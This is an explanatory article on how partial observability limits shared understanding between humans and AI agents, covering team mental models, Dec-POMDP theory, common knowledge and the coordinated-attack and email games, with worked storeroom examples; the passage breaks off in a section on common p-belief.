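# Partial observability and the limits of shared understanding between humans and AI agents in sequential tasks

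## The subject and its basic terms

When a person and an AI agent work together on a task with many steps, they rarely see the same things. Each forms a view of the task's state and of what the other is doing, and these views can diverge without either noticing. Decision theorists, psychologists who study teamwork, roboticists and language researchers have all worked on this problem, often under different names.

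Suppose a cook is chopping onions in a kitchen with their back to the room. Behind them, a robot takes the last clean plate from the rack, puts a finished portion on it and carries it out. A minute later the cook turns round with a hot pan, walks to the rack and finds it empty. Both acted sensibly, since the robot needed a plate and the cook went to where the plates had been.

The cook and the robot may have understood four things differently. The simplest is the state of the world. The rack is empty but the cook thinks it holds a plate, a mistake that one short sentence from the robot would have corrected.

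The cook and the robot may also have different goals. The cook may have been saving that plate for the fish, while the robot was working through the orders from oldest to newest. Telling the cook that the rack is empty would not resolve this disagreement, because the two would have wanted the plate for different dishes even if the cook had seen it leave the rack.

The cook and the robot also make assumptions about what the other can do and will do next. The cook may assume that the robot washes dishes and restocks the rack as it works, when it can't wash anything. The robot may have predicted that the cook would keep chopping for another five minutes, by which time the dishwasher would have finished.

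Finally, the partners can differ over what the other knows. The robot has a correct record of the rack and may also be right about the cook's goal, yet it stays silent because its software assumes the cook heard the plate being lifted. An engineer who checked only the robot's map of the kitchen would miss this error.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) make similar distinctions in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*. In their framework, each partner has a model of the whole task, a model of its own abilities and goals, and a model of the other partner. The framework also includes the true task, which neither partner knows. It separates the robot's estimate of what the cook believes from the robot's own view of the truth. A robot that treated these as the same could never represent the cook as mistaken, so it would have no reason to speak up. A robot that does represent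 the mistake can try to correct the cook's belief by saying that the rack is empty, or it can act to fit that belief, for example by putting a clean plate back before the cook turns round.

### One agent acting over time

A sequential task is a series of actions in which earlier actions change what later ones can achieve. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the plates are, how hot the pan is and which orders are waiting. An observation is the information an agent receives at a given step, such as a glance, a camera frame, a spoken remark or a line in a log. An agent's history is all of its observations and actions so far. The cook saw one plate on the rack and then spent several minutes preparing onions, so the plate's removal is in the robot's history but not the cook's.

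Partial observability is the condition in which an agent's observations do not reveal the full state. Most work is done under this condition. The agent must therefore act on a belief, which in decision theory means a probability distribution over the possible states, given what the agent has seen and done. Suppose the cook saw a plate on the rack ten minutes ago and the robot usually leaves the rack alone. The cook might then assign a probability of 0.9 to finding a plate there and 0.1 to finding none. That reasoning is sound, even though the cook then finds the rack empty.

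A policy is a rule that says what an agent does after each history. The cook's policy might be to fetch a plate from the rack when the food is ready and, if the rack is empty, to look in the dishwasher. Because the rule depends on the history, two agents with the same policy may act differently if they have seen different things. A partner who knows the policy but not the history therefore cannot be sure what the agent will do next. Two standard formal models of such tasks make these ideas precise: the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for one agent, and the decentralized version (Dec-POMDP) for several agents who share a reward.

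Agents can also hold second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another agent believes. For example, an onlooker who knows the rack is empty may believe that the cook thinks there is a plate on it. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. It lets the onlooker expect the cook to walk to the empty rack. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, takes an example from *Hamlet*, in which Gertrude knows that Polonius is hiding behind the wall hanging and knows that Hamlet is unaware of it. Audiences follow the scene easily, although they have to keep track of what each character knows.

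The nesting can go further, to what the cook thinks the robot thinks the cook knows. If it continues without end, it leads to what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Zahedi and colleagues note that in practice people seldom reason through many levels, and that most of the AI work they survey also avoids the deeper ones.

Words such as "believes" and "knows" apply only loosely to machines. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying human-like comprehension. Similarly, a robot "believes" that the rack is empty if it stores that estimate and acts on it.

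### Mental models, single and shared

A belief about the rack can change in a second, but the knowledge a person uses to form such beliefs changes much more slowly. Psychologists call this knowledge a mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of how a task, a machine or a partner works. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) quotes an influential 1986 definition by Rouse and Morris of a mental model as the mechanism that lets people describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, Kenneth Craik had already written of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Johnson-Laird popularized the present term in the 1980s.

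A person can use a mental model in this sense to simulate what will happen. The cook can imagine sending the robot for butter and foresee that it will block the oven door on the way back. Mental models also leave a great deal out, and some of what they contain is false. The review cites Donald Norman's example of people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to. They get the right answers even though their model of the calculator is wrong.

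Researchers can't observe a person's mental model directly. They have to infer it from the person's actions or answers to questions, so the result is their own model of someone else's model. A robot that has to work out what the cook expects is in much the same position.

Around 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea from individuals to teams to inform thinking about team training. They hypothesized that people who have similar models of the task and of one another can predict each other's needs, and so can coordinate even when there is no time to talk. *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) proposed four such models. One covers the equipment and how it works. Another covers the task's procedures, how the task is likely to unfold and how to respond. The team interaction model covers who is responsible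 for what and how members communicate, and the team model covers each teammate's knowledge, preferences, strengths and weaknesses.

Later researchers grouped the four categories into two: taskwork, which covers the equipment and the task, and teamwork, which covers the roles and the people. A cook who does not know that the dishwasher runs for forty minutes has a gap in taskwork knowledge. If the cook wrongly believes that the robot restocks the rack, the error is about teamwork, and learning more about the dishwasher will not correct it.

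Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, two of whom helped originate the theory, write in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that team members' models have to be compatible, so that each member can interpret and predict what the others do, and that overlap is not what matters. The word "shared" is therefore slightly unfortunate, since it suggests that everyone should have the same picture. Their example is a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a second officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but does need to know when the radar scope is not giving the officer some crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. Similarly, the cook needs to know that the robot takes plates without announcing it, but not how its gripper works. The robot needs to predict that the cook will want a plate when the pan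 comes off the heat, but doesn't need to know anything about seasoning fish.

Stout and colleagues also distinguish strategic knowledge from knowledge of facts and knowledge of procedures. Strategic knowledge includes what to do when a plan fails or information is missing, and they consider it the most important kind when conditions keep changing. In the kitchen, for example, both partners may know where the plates are kept and the order of steps for serving a dish, but have no shared understanding of who does what when the plates run out.

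Agreement is also distinct from accuracy. If the cook and the robot both wrongly believe that there is a spare stack of plates in the cupboard, their models match but they still have no plates. The 2022 review notes that agreement can be enough where the exact rule is unimportant, as with the side on which people pass in a corridor. It is not enough where beliefs can be true or false. The review also treats teammates' impression of how well they understand each other as a separate quantity. This impression can be quite wrong; the cook may have believed that the two understood each other fully until reaching the rack. Experiments are needed to determine how much each of these contributes to a team's performance.

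### Awareness, common ground and trust

Situation awareness is what a person notices, understands and expects about the current state of a task. The engineer Mica Endsley treats these as three levels, each dependent on the one before. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. The cook failed at the first level because their attention was on a chopping board, and a good mental model of the kitchen could not make up for an event they never noticed.

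Common ground is the information that partners treat as already established between them. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call adding to it "grounding", which requires only that both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. If the robot says "last plate" and the cook answers "right", that is probably enough. But if the extractor fan drowned out the remark, it added nothing to their common ground, even though the robot logged the message as sent.

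Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. For example, a cook may trust the robot to bring plates but still fetch them by hand because that is quicker. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust when it falls short of them.

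### Why an AI partner is a special case

Two human cooks could have had the same trouble with the plate, but a cook can usually guess what another cook knows by imagining what they themselves would have noticed from the other side of the room. This guess is much less reliable when the partner is a machine. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs by an expert committee of the US National Academies, warns that people and AI systems have very different sensors and sources of information, and will probably interpret what they receive through quite different models.

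The difference comes partly from what each can sense. A robot with a ceiling camera can see the rack and the cook's back at once but may be unable to smell burning onions. A software agent may read files, logs and sensor feeds that its user never opens, while the user remembers a phone call from that morning that no file records. Having the missing fact does not help much if the other partner is the one who needs it. Under Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, a team has good awareness when every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The robot and the cook did not meet this standard, because the cook needed to know that the plate was gone and only the robot knew.

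Humans and chatbots also differ in memory. Two colleagues can draw on the hundred evenings they have worked together. Chatbots, Clark argues, lack a human biography, which limits the common ground they can build with a particular person. They also belong to none of the communities, such as a profession or a home town, from which people guess what a stranger is likely to know. A nuclear physicist can assume that another physicist in the field knows much of its vocabulary, but has to wonder whether a chatbot does. Clark thinks people cope by going along with the pretence that the machine is a real partner of an unusual type.

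An agent built on a language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and from whatever it retrieves from storage. People often cannot tell what this material includes. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe this difficulty from their experience with their own shared repository of goals, plans and meeting transcripts. They add that stored material can remain after it has lost its meaning. A plan may sit unchanged in a file after the team has agreed on a different one in conversation, and an agent that reads the file will follow the old plan. Giving a person and an agent access to the same documents therefore does not by itself give them the same understanding, because someone still has to establish which documents still apply and why.

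The differences also make it harder to decide who should model whom. Much research has examined how people can better understand an AI system. The 2022 review argues that a team of humans and machines needs models in both directions, and Lindley and colleagues observe that often the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. In the kitchen, such a robot has no estimate of what the cook heard. The cook, standing at the empty rack, could not tell it from a robot that wrongly assumed the cook had heard the plate, but the two need different repairs. The robot that guessed wrong needs better evidence about what the cook noticed, while the robot with no estimate needs some way to represent the cook's knowledge.

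## What partial observation does to a joint task

A robot that keeps track of what the cook knows needs a model in which the two see different things. Decision theorists build such a model by starting with a single agent and then adding a second. The kitchen is too complicated to calculate by hand, so we will use a smaller task. A machine part is equally likely to be in the left or the right storeroom, and a person and an AI-controlled robot have to meet in the room that holds it. Each gets a private signal about where the part is, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's signal.

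### One agent with a hidden state

Suppose first that the AI works alone. Its problem is then a POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for solving such problems from operations research into AI. The model has eight components, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes as (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, b₀):

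- S is the set of states. Here the part is on the left or on the right.
- A is the set of actions, such as looking again, going left or going right.
- O is the set of observations, here a signal pointing left or right.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. For now the part stays where it is.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. It is 0.8 for a correct signal and 0.2 for a wrong one.
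- R is the reward at each step.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
- b₀ is the initial belief, here 0.5 for each room.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over s gives the probability of each state after the action, before the agent observes anything. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

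If the AI's first signal points left, its belief in the left room rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it looks again and a second independent signal also points left, the belief becomes 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the second signal points right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

The agent can now discard its history. As Garrido-Merchán recounts, Åström showed in 1965 that the current belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well. Even after looking a hundred times, the agent needs to remember only the probability that the part is on the left.

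### Two agents with separate histories

Adding the person turns the model into a Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), each agent has its own set of actions and set of observations. The transitions and the reward depend on both agents' actions, and Z gives the probability of each pair of observations. The agents share a single reward, but each agent's policy takes only that agent's own history as input. The designer looks for the joint policy (one policy for each agent) with the highest expected total reward.

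A model with a shared reward can still include the cook who was saving the plate for the fish while the robot worked through the oldest orders, if the goal is part of the hidden state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study a two-player Dec-POMDP between a human and an AI assistant in which the reward depends on a parameter that only the human observes. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) similarly models a building task in which the person and the robot both see the structure so far, but each has a private view of the target. If the partners would still want different things after learning everything, the model needs a separate reward for each, which makes it a partially observable stochastic game.

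In the storeroom, the team earns 10 if both go to the room with the part, 0 if both go to the wrong room and −10 if they split up. They choose at the same moment and cannot talk. Each has four possible rules: always go left, always go right, follow its own signal, or do the opposite of its signal.

If each follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split with probability 0.32. The expected reward is 0.64 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 3.2. If both ignore their signals and always go left, they never split and earn 10 half the time, for an average of 5. The table gives the expected reward for all sixteen pairs of rules.

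| Person's rule | AI always left | AI always right | AI follows its signal | AI does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5 | −10 | −1 | −4 |
| Always right | −10 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Follows own signal | −1 | −1 | 3.2 | −5.2 |
| Does the opposite | −4 | −4 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

No pair of rules earns more than 5, and picking rules at random does not help, since that only averages the entries. The team could have earned 5 with no signals, so private information does not help here until the partners share it. If the AI announces its signal, which takes one bit, and both follow it, they reach the right room together 80% of the time and earn 8 on average. Adding the person's signal would not raise this, because when the two signals agree the decision is the same, and when they disagree the rooms are equally likely.

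The table also shows that the partners gain from always going left only if they switch to it together. A person who notices that following private signals earns only 3.2, and switches alone, lowers the team's reward to −1.

The best strategy depends on how accurate the signals are and how large the penalty for a split is. Following private signals would beat always going left if the signals were right more than about 86% of the time, or if the penalty were less than about 4.4, with everything else unchanged. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar problem in which two rescuers choose between two doors, again with signals that are right 80% of the time, but lose 10 if both choose the wrong door. When the penalty for splitting up is 20, the rescuers do best by ignoring their signals. When it is 2, following the signals earns 5.36, against 0 for ignoring them. He concludes that anyone testing such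 a team should check the penalty for a split before deciding that an agent which ignores its observations has failed to learn.

### Why one belief cannot serve both

If the person's signal points left and the AI's points right, the person puts the probability that the part is on the left at 0.8, and the AI puts it at 0.2. Neither has made a mistake that the other could point out, so they have no single belief about the part to act on.

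The lone AI could act on just its belief about where the part was, but in the joint task the person and the AI must each also predict where the other will go. Suppose a person's own signal pointed left. They believe the part is in the left room with probability 0.8, but the probability that the AI's signal also pointed left is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A person who received no signal but heard the AI announce "left" also believes the part is in the left room with probability 0.8, but knows what the AI saw. If the AI follows its signal, going left earns 8 for the person who heard the announcement and only 3.2 for the person with the private signal, even though their beliefs about the part are the same.

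The team's planner needs a probability for every combination of the state and everyone's histories. Garrido-Merchán writes these out for the rescuers, and the numbers are the same for the storeroom. Of the eight combinations, the one where the part is on the left and both signals point left has probability 0.32, and the one where the part is on the left and both signals point right has probability 0.02. If each partner received ten such signals, the list would grow to about 2.1 million combinations, because each partner would have 1,024 possible histories and the part could be in either of two rooms.

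A person's best action in a joint task depends on the AI's history and policy, and the AI may have chosen its policy by considering what the person believes. So in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), each agent keeps a joint belief over the states and the other agents' policies. If each agent also models how the other models it, the beliefs nest without end. A fixed policy that the partner knows would stop this regress, but partners who meet for the first time seldom have one.

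### How hard the best joint policy is to find

Bernstein and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to decide whether some joint policy can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a single agent in a POMDP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time, even if finding that answer takes much longer. Both results apply when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

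No polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs, because NEXP provably contains problems that no such algorithm can solve. Bernstein and colleagues say only that the same is probably true of POMDPs. They also expect that, in the worst case, exact methods need doubly exponential time for Dec-POMDPs and exponential time for POMDPs.

The number of joint policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. With a fourth step, the pair has more than one billion.

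A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy if there is a clever way to search them. Bernstein and colleagues ruled this out for Dec-POMDPs by turning a known hard puzzle into one. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a huge square grid without breaking rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's position. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the top left corner.

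A single agent who saw both positions could choose two compatible tiles on the spot. When two agents are separated, neither knows which position the other must answer for. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a tile for every position, which means they have solved the whole puzzle.

The theorem concerns the worst case, for a planner who knows the whole model and wants the exact optimum. The storeroom is also a Dec-POMDP, but it can be solved with sixteen sums. Goldman and Zilberstein identified useful classes of problems between these extremes in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), and solved some of them in polynomial time. They also found that letting the agents communicate did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. A message can greatly raise a team's reward, as in the storeroom, but the planner must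 also work out when to send one and what to put in it.

### Planning from what both partners know

Partners usually have some information in common, such as the instructions they both received or the messages they have exchanged. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this common information to turn a problem with several decision makers into a problem with one, an imagined coordinator that sees only what all the agents know. The coordinator never sees the person's private signal, so it can't use that signal to tell the person to go left or right. But it can give the person a rule, such as "go where your signal points", and give the AI another. Each agent then applies its rule, called a prescription, to its private data.

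The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private information, the observations are whatever the agents newly share, and the actions are sets of prescriptions. The coordinator can therefore keep a single belief and update it by Bayes' rule. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy for the original team has a corresponding coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the best coordinator strategy yields the team's best joint policy.

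In a small example, two controllers see the same binary observation, and each also sees a private one before choosing between two actions. Searching all pairs of strategies means checking 256 pairs. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the common observation, with 16 pairs of prescriptions to check in each, for a total of 32.

In the silent storeroom, the partners share only their knowledge of the odds, the payoffs and the accuracy of the signals. The coordinator chooses among the sixteen entries in the table, and the best is to send both partners to the same fixed room. Once the AI announces its signal, this becomes common information, and the coordinator sends both partners to the room the signal indicates.

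The person and the AI can each work out what a coordinator would choose without one actually existing, because the choice depends only on information they both have. But they must break ties in the same way. In the silent storeroom, always choosing left and always choosing right are equally good, but if the person settles on left while the AI settles on right, they earn −10. The method also assumes that whatever one agent shares reaches the others, which isn't true when messages are unreliable.

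The number of prescriptions still grows exponentially with the number of possible private observations. An agent with four possible private observations and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions, and a pair of such agents has 6,561 combinations. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents with eight private observations and four actions each have about 280 trillion combinations at a single step. He concludes that the method is practical when agents hold little private information, which usually means that someone has designed the task so that most observations are public.

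### What time adds

So far the part has stayed where it was. Suppose instead that at each step there is a 5% chance that someone moves it without the person seeing, and that nobody puts it back. The probability that the person's memory of its location is still right after n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after ten steps, 49% after fourteen and 36% after twenty.

A person who knows this rate can account for it in the prediction part of the belief update, which lowers their confidence at each step even though they observe nothing new. If they instead treat the memory as a fact, they remain certain while their chance of being right falls to about one in three. An AI that moved the object, by contrast, knows exactly where it is.

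Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, divide what two agents know into a common history and what each has not shared. Their example shows that agents can choose matching actions and still choose badly. Two robots are looking for fires, and each has just found its own cell empty but has not reported this. Each is sure about its own cell and unsure about the other's, so both decide to swap places. If they had pooled their observations, they would have seen that both cells were probably empty and gone together to check a third. Shimron and Indelman propose that each robot consider what the other may have seen, estimate how likely each joint action is to be the best one given all the data, and ask to communicate when no action is likely enough.

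*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these costs in simulated homes. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by a language model, carried out 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Each kept a record of where objects were and updated it only from its own view, so the record went out of date when the partner moved something in another room. In one condition, the two merged their records whenever they were in the same room. This barely changed success rates, but it shortened the average task from 4,118 simulation steps to 3,081 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the planner, and from 3,857 to 2,951 with DeepSeek V3.2.

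The researchers also tested two Llama models with both agents given a complete and current record at all times. Tasks became 43% shorter, but 94% of the unnecessary rearranging remained with the smaller model and 86% with the larger one. Missing knowledge about objects therefore slowed these teams considerably but explained little of their wasted work. Two agents that both know where a plate is can still both set off to fetch it. The experiment involved no people, and each configuration ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

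### Reading an observation through the partner's policy

Suppose only the AI could have moved the object, and the person has heard nothing from it for twenty steps. If the AI announces every move, the object must still be in place. If it never announces moves, its silence is uninformative, and the probability that the object is still in place remains 36%. If it announces half of its moves, that probability is about 53%. The person observes the same silence in all three cases, so these differences come only from the AI's announcement policy.

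Emmons and colleagues state the general point as Proposition 2.2 of their paper. If the AI plays a fixed policy, and the human knows that policy and the rules of the game, the human can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world. Events they consider 70% likely, for example, happen 70% of the time. The proof treats the AI as part of the environment. It enlarges the hidden state to include everything that has happened in the world, everything the AI has observed and the AI's latest action. Since the human knows how the AI turns observations into actions, they know how this larger state changes and can apply the usual POMDP update. The result holds even if the AI interferes with what the human sees, because the human knows the policy that produces the interference.

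A person who is wrong about the policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the AI walks first in the storeroom, in full view, and goes left. The person thinks it is following its signal, but it always goes left. If the person's own signal also points left, they will give the left room a probability of 0.94, when the correct figure is 0.8. If their signal points right, they will give it 0.5, when the correct figure is 0.2. They should join the AI on the left either way, since the penalty for splitting up is so large, but the error will affect what they do next, such as how long they search the shelves before trying the other room.

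People rarely know an AI's policy exactly, but the proposition does not require them to. Emmons and colleagues note that a calibrated prior over possible policies is enough. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, the person can keep up by knowing the rule it follows to change. Both conditions are hard to meet when the assistant has just received a software update.

A person can also be wrong about where the AI's information comes from. If both storeroom signals came from the same camera, two signals pointing left would count as one piece of evidence, and the right belief would be 0.8. A person who thought the signals were independent would again arrive at 0.94. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this kind of double counting mathematically. In its model, when the person's and the AI's information overlap to an intermediate degree, a weak AI leaves the person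 worse off than no AI, but a sufficiently capable one still helps.

The AI has the same problem in reverse. In the building task with private target views, the robot can update its belief about the person's target only if it has a model of how people with a given target act and speak. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, built an agent for a maze game in which two players take turns moving one token but see different walls. The agent estimates the human's walls from the human's moves. A move through a gap shows that the gap exists, but the agent gives less weight to a move the human never makes as evidence of a wall, because the human may not have tried it.

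Sharing facts without their origin can do harm. When Szlatincsán and colleagues let the agents merge their records, an agent could not tell which entries came from its partner. With the smallest planner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, merging records lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. When each agent could also see what its partner was doing while they were in the same room, the rate was 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not connect unexplained changes in the world to its partner's actions, but they did not test this directly.

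## Common knowledge, agreement and how much of each a team needs

In the storeroom, one announcement raised the team's expected reward from 5 to 8, but only because it was certain to arrive and both partners knew that. If messages can get lost, the AI has to choose a room without knowing whether the person heard the announcement. The person could reply "got it", but that reply could get lost too.

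### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists know this difficulty from a story about two generals, which Gray introduced in 1978. Their divisions are camped on two hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but either division will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that no exchange of messages will get the generals to attack, even if every message arrives.

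General A sends General B the order "attack at dawn". A can't tell whether the order arrived, so A won't attack without an acknowledgement. B receives the order and sends one, but can't tell whether it arrived, so B can't count on A attacking. A would then have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

The proof is by induction on the number of delivered messages. If none arrives, B does not know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k messages are never enough but that k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may attack alone, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. Both then attack after only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption.

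Halpern and Moses also explain the result through levels of knowledge. At the first level everyone knows a fact, at the second everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge includes every such level. Each delivered message adds at most one level. B learns of the plan when the order arrives, and A learns that B knows when the acknowledgement arrives, but B doesn't know that A has learned this. Guaranteeing a joint attack requires every level, which no finite number of messages can provide.

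Other tasks need only a few levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already know that at least one of them is muddy, but they will never work out the answer unless he announces this in front of both. After the announcement, Alice can reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered "yes" to the first question. When Bob answers "no", she knows she is muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because Alice would not have known that Bob had heard.

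The impossibility result depends on what "unreliable" means. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) say communication is not guaranteed if messages might stop arriving at any point and an agent who hears nothing must consider it possible that none of its own messages arrived. Under these conditions, anything that becomes common knowledge would have done so without any messages.

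Even guaranteed delivery may not produce common knowledge. Suppose every message from Alice reaches Bob within a nanosecond, but Bob cannot tell exactly when she sent it. One nanosecond after sending, Alice knows that Bob has the message. But Bob may think it arrived instantly, in which case Alice would not yet be sure he has it. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another nanosecond, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If the two share a clock and Alice writes the sending time on the message, it becomes common knowledge one nanosecond after she sends it.

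### Lossy messages in the storeroom

Unlike the generals, who insist on certainty, the storeroom team wants the highest average reward. Suppose the AI follows its signal and sends a message only when the signal points right. The message arrives with probability q. The person ignores their own signal and goes right if the message arrives and left if it doesn't.

Half the time the AI's signal points left. Both then go left and earn 8 on average. The other half of the time, they both go right and earn 8 on average if the message arrives, but they split up and lose 10 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

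0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × [8q − 10(1 − q)] = 9q − 1.

If q is greater than 2/3, this beats the 5 the team can earn by always going left. At q = 0.9, the team earns 7.1.

A cautious designer might want the AI to go right only after the person acknowledges the message. Suppose the acknowledgement also arrives with probability q. If the first message gets lost, both go left. This is safe, but it is usually the wrong room and earns 2 on average. If the message arrives but the acknowledgement gets lost, the person goes right and the AI goes left. The expected reward becomes 9q² − 6q + 5, which is lower than without the acknowledgement for every q between 2/3 and 1. At q = 0.9 it is 6.89.

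The acknowledgement moves the doubt from the AI to the person, who must go right without knowing whether the reply arrived. At q = 0.9, it reduces the chance of a split only from 5% to 4.5% and adds a 5% chance that both ignore a signal pointing right.

The designer could also make the person wait for a confirmation of the acknowledgement. In general, if the last partner to commit waits for the k-th message and the other waits for the one before it, the team earns 5 + qᵏ⁻¹(9q − 6). Each extra confirmation multiplies the gain over always going left by q.

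| Number of messages in the chain | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acknowledgement) | 5.30 | 7.10 | 7.91 |
| 2 (one acknowledgement) | 5.21 | 6.89 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 5.15 | 6.70 | 7.85 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 5.81 | 7.66 |

The AI would do better to send its original message twice. If losses are independent and q = 0.9, at least one copy arrives 99% of the time, and the team earns 7.91. Acknowledgements are still useful if the AI has time to resend the message when no reply comes.

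### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that confirmations can do more damage when each player pursues their own interests. Only one of two players learns which of two coordination games they are playing, and they exchange messages that may get lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the game with generals. The first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared and, if so, sends a message to the second. Each general then confirms every message that arrives, until one gets lost. A general earns 1 for taking part in a successful attack and 0 for staying in camp, but loses a large amount M for attacking alone or attacking a prepared enemy.

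Suppose the second general hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared or the first message got lost, and if losses are rare enough, the enemy is more likely to be prepared. The second general therefore stays in camp. Now suppose the first general sends a message but gets no confirmation. Either the message or the confirmation got lost, and the probability that it was the message is 1/(1 + q), which is always more than half. Since the second general will probably stay in camp, the first should too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so neither ever attacks. Making the channel more reliable doesn't help, because the probability stays above one half, which is too high a risk for a general who could lose M.

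Morris and Shin trace the result to two assumptions, that the generals can't commit to a plan in advance and that each would rather the other attacked alone. If either assumption is dropped, they can coordinate with high probability. Coordination is easier for the storeroom partners because they share a reward. If the AI has sent its message and received no acknowledgement, then at q = 0.9 the probability that the person heard it and is going right is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The AI does better by going right whenever this probability is above 0.4, because both kinds of split are equally bad for the team and the right-hand room is more likely to hold the part. It should therefore ignore the missing acknowledgement, which brings the expected reward back to 7.1. With M = 10, a general should attack only if the probability that the other will attack is at least 0.91.

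Even self-interested generals can coordinate through a simpler channel. Morris and Shin show that if the first general sends one message and the second does not reply, there is an equilibrium in which the first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks on receiving the message. This equilibrium exists if the chance of losing the message is below 1/(M + 1). A mediator can also help by informing both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that they can then choose the riskier but more rewarding action if messages are seldom lost, even if neither knows what the other knows about the game.

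### Common p-belief

If the generals can stay in camp despite many levels of knowledge but attack after one message, counting levels is a poor measure of how close a team is to common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a better measure, common p-belief. It replaces every "knows" in the endless chain that defines common knowledge with "believes with probability at least p".

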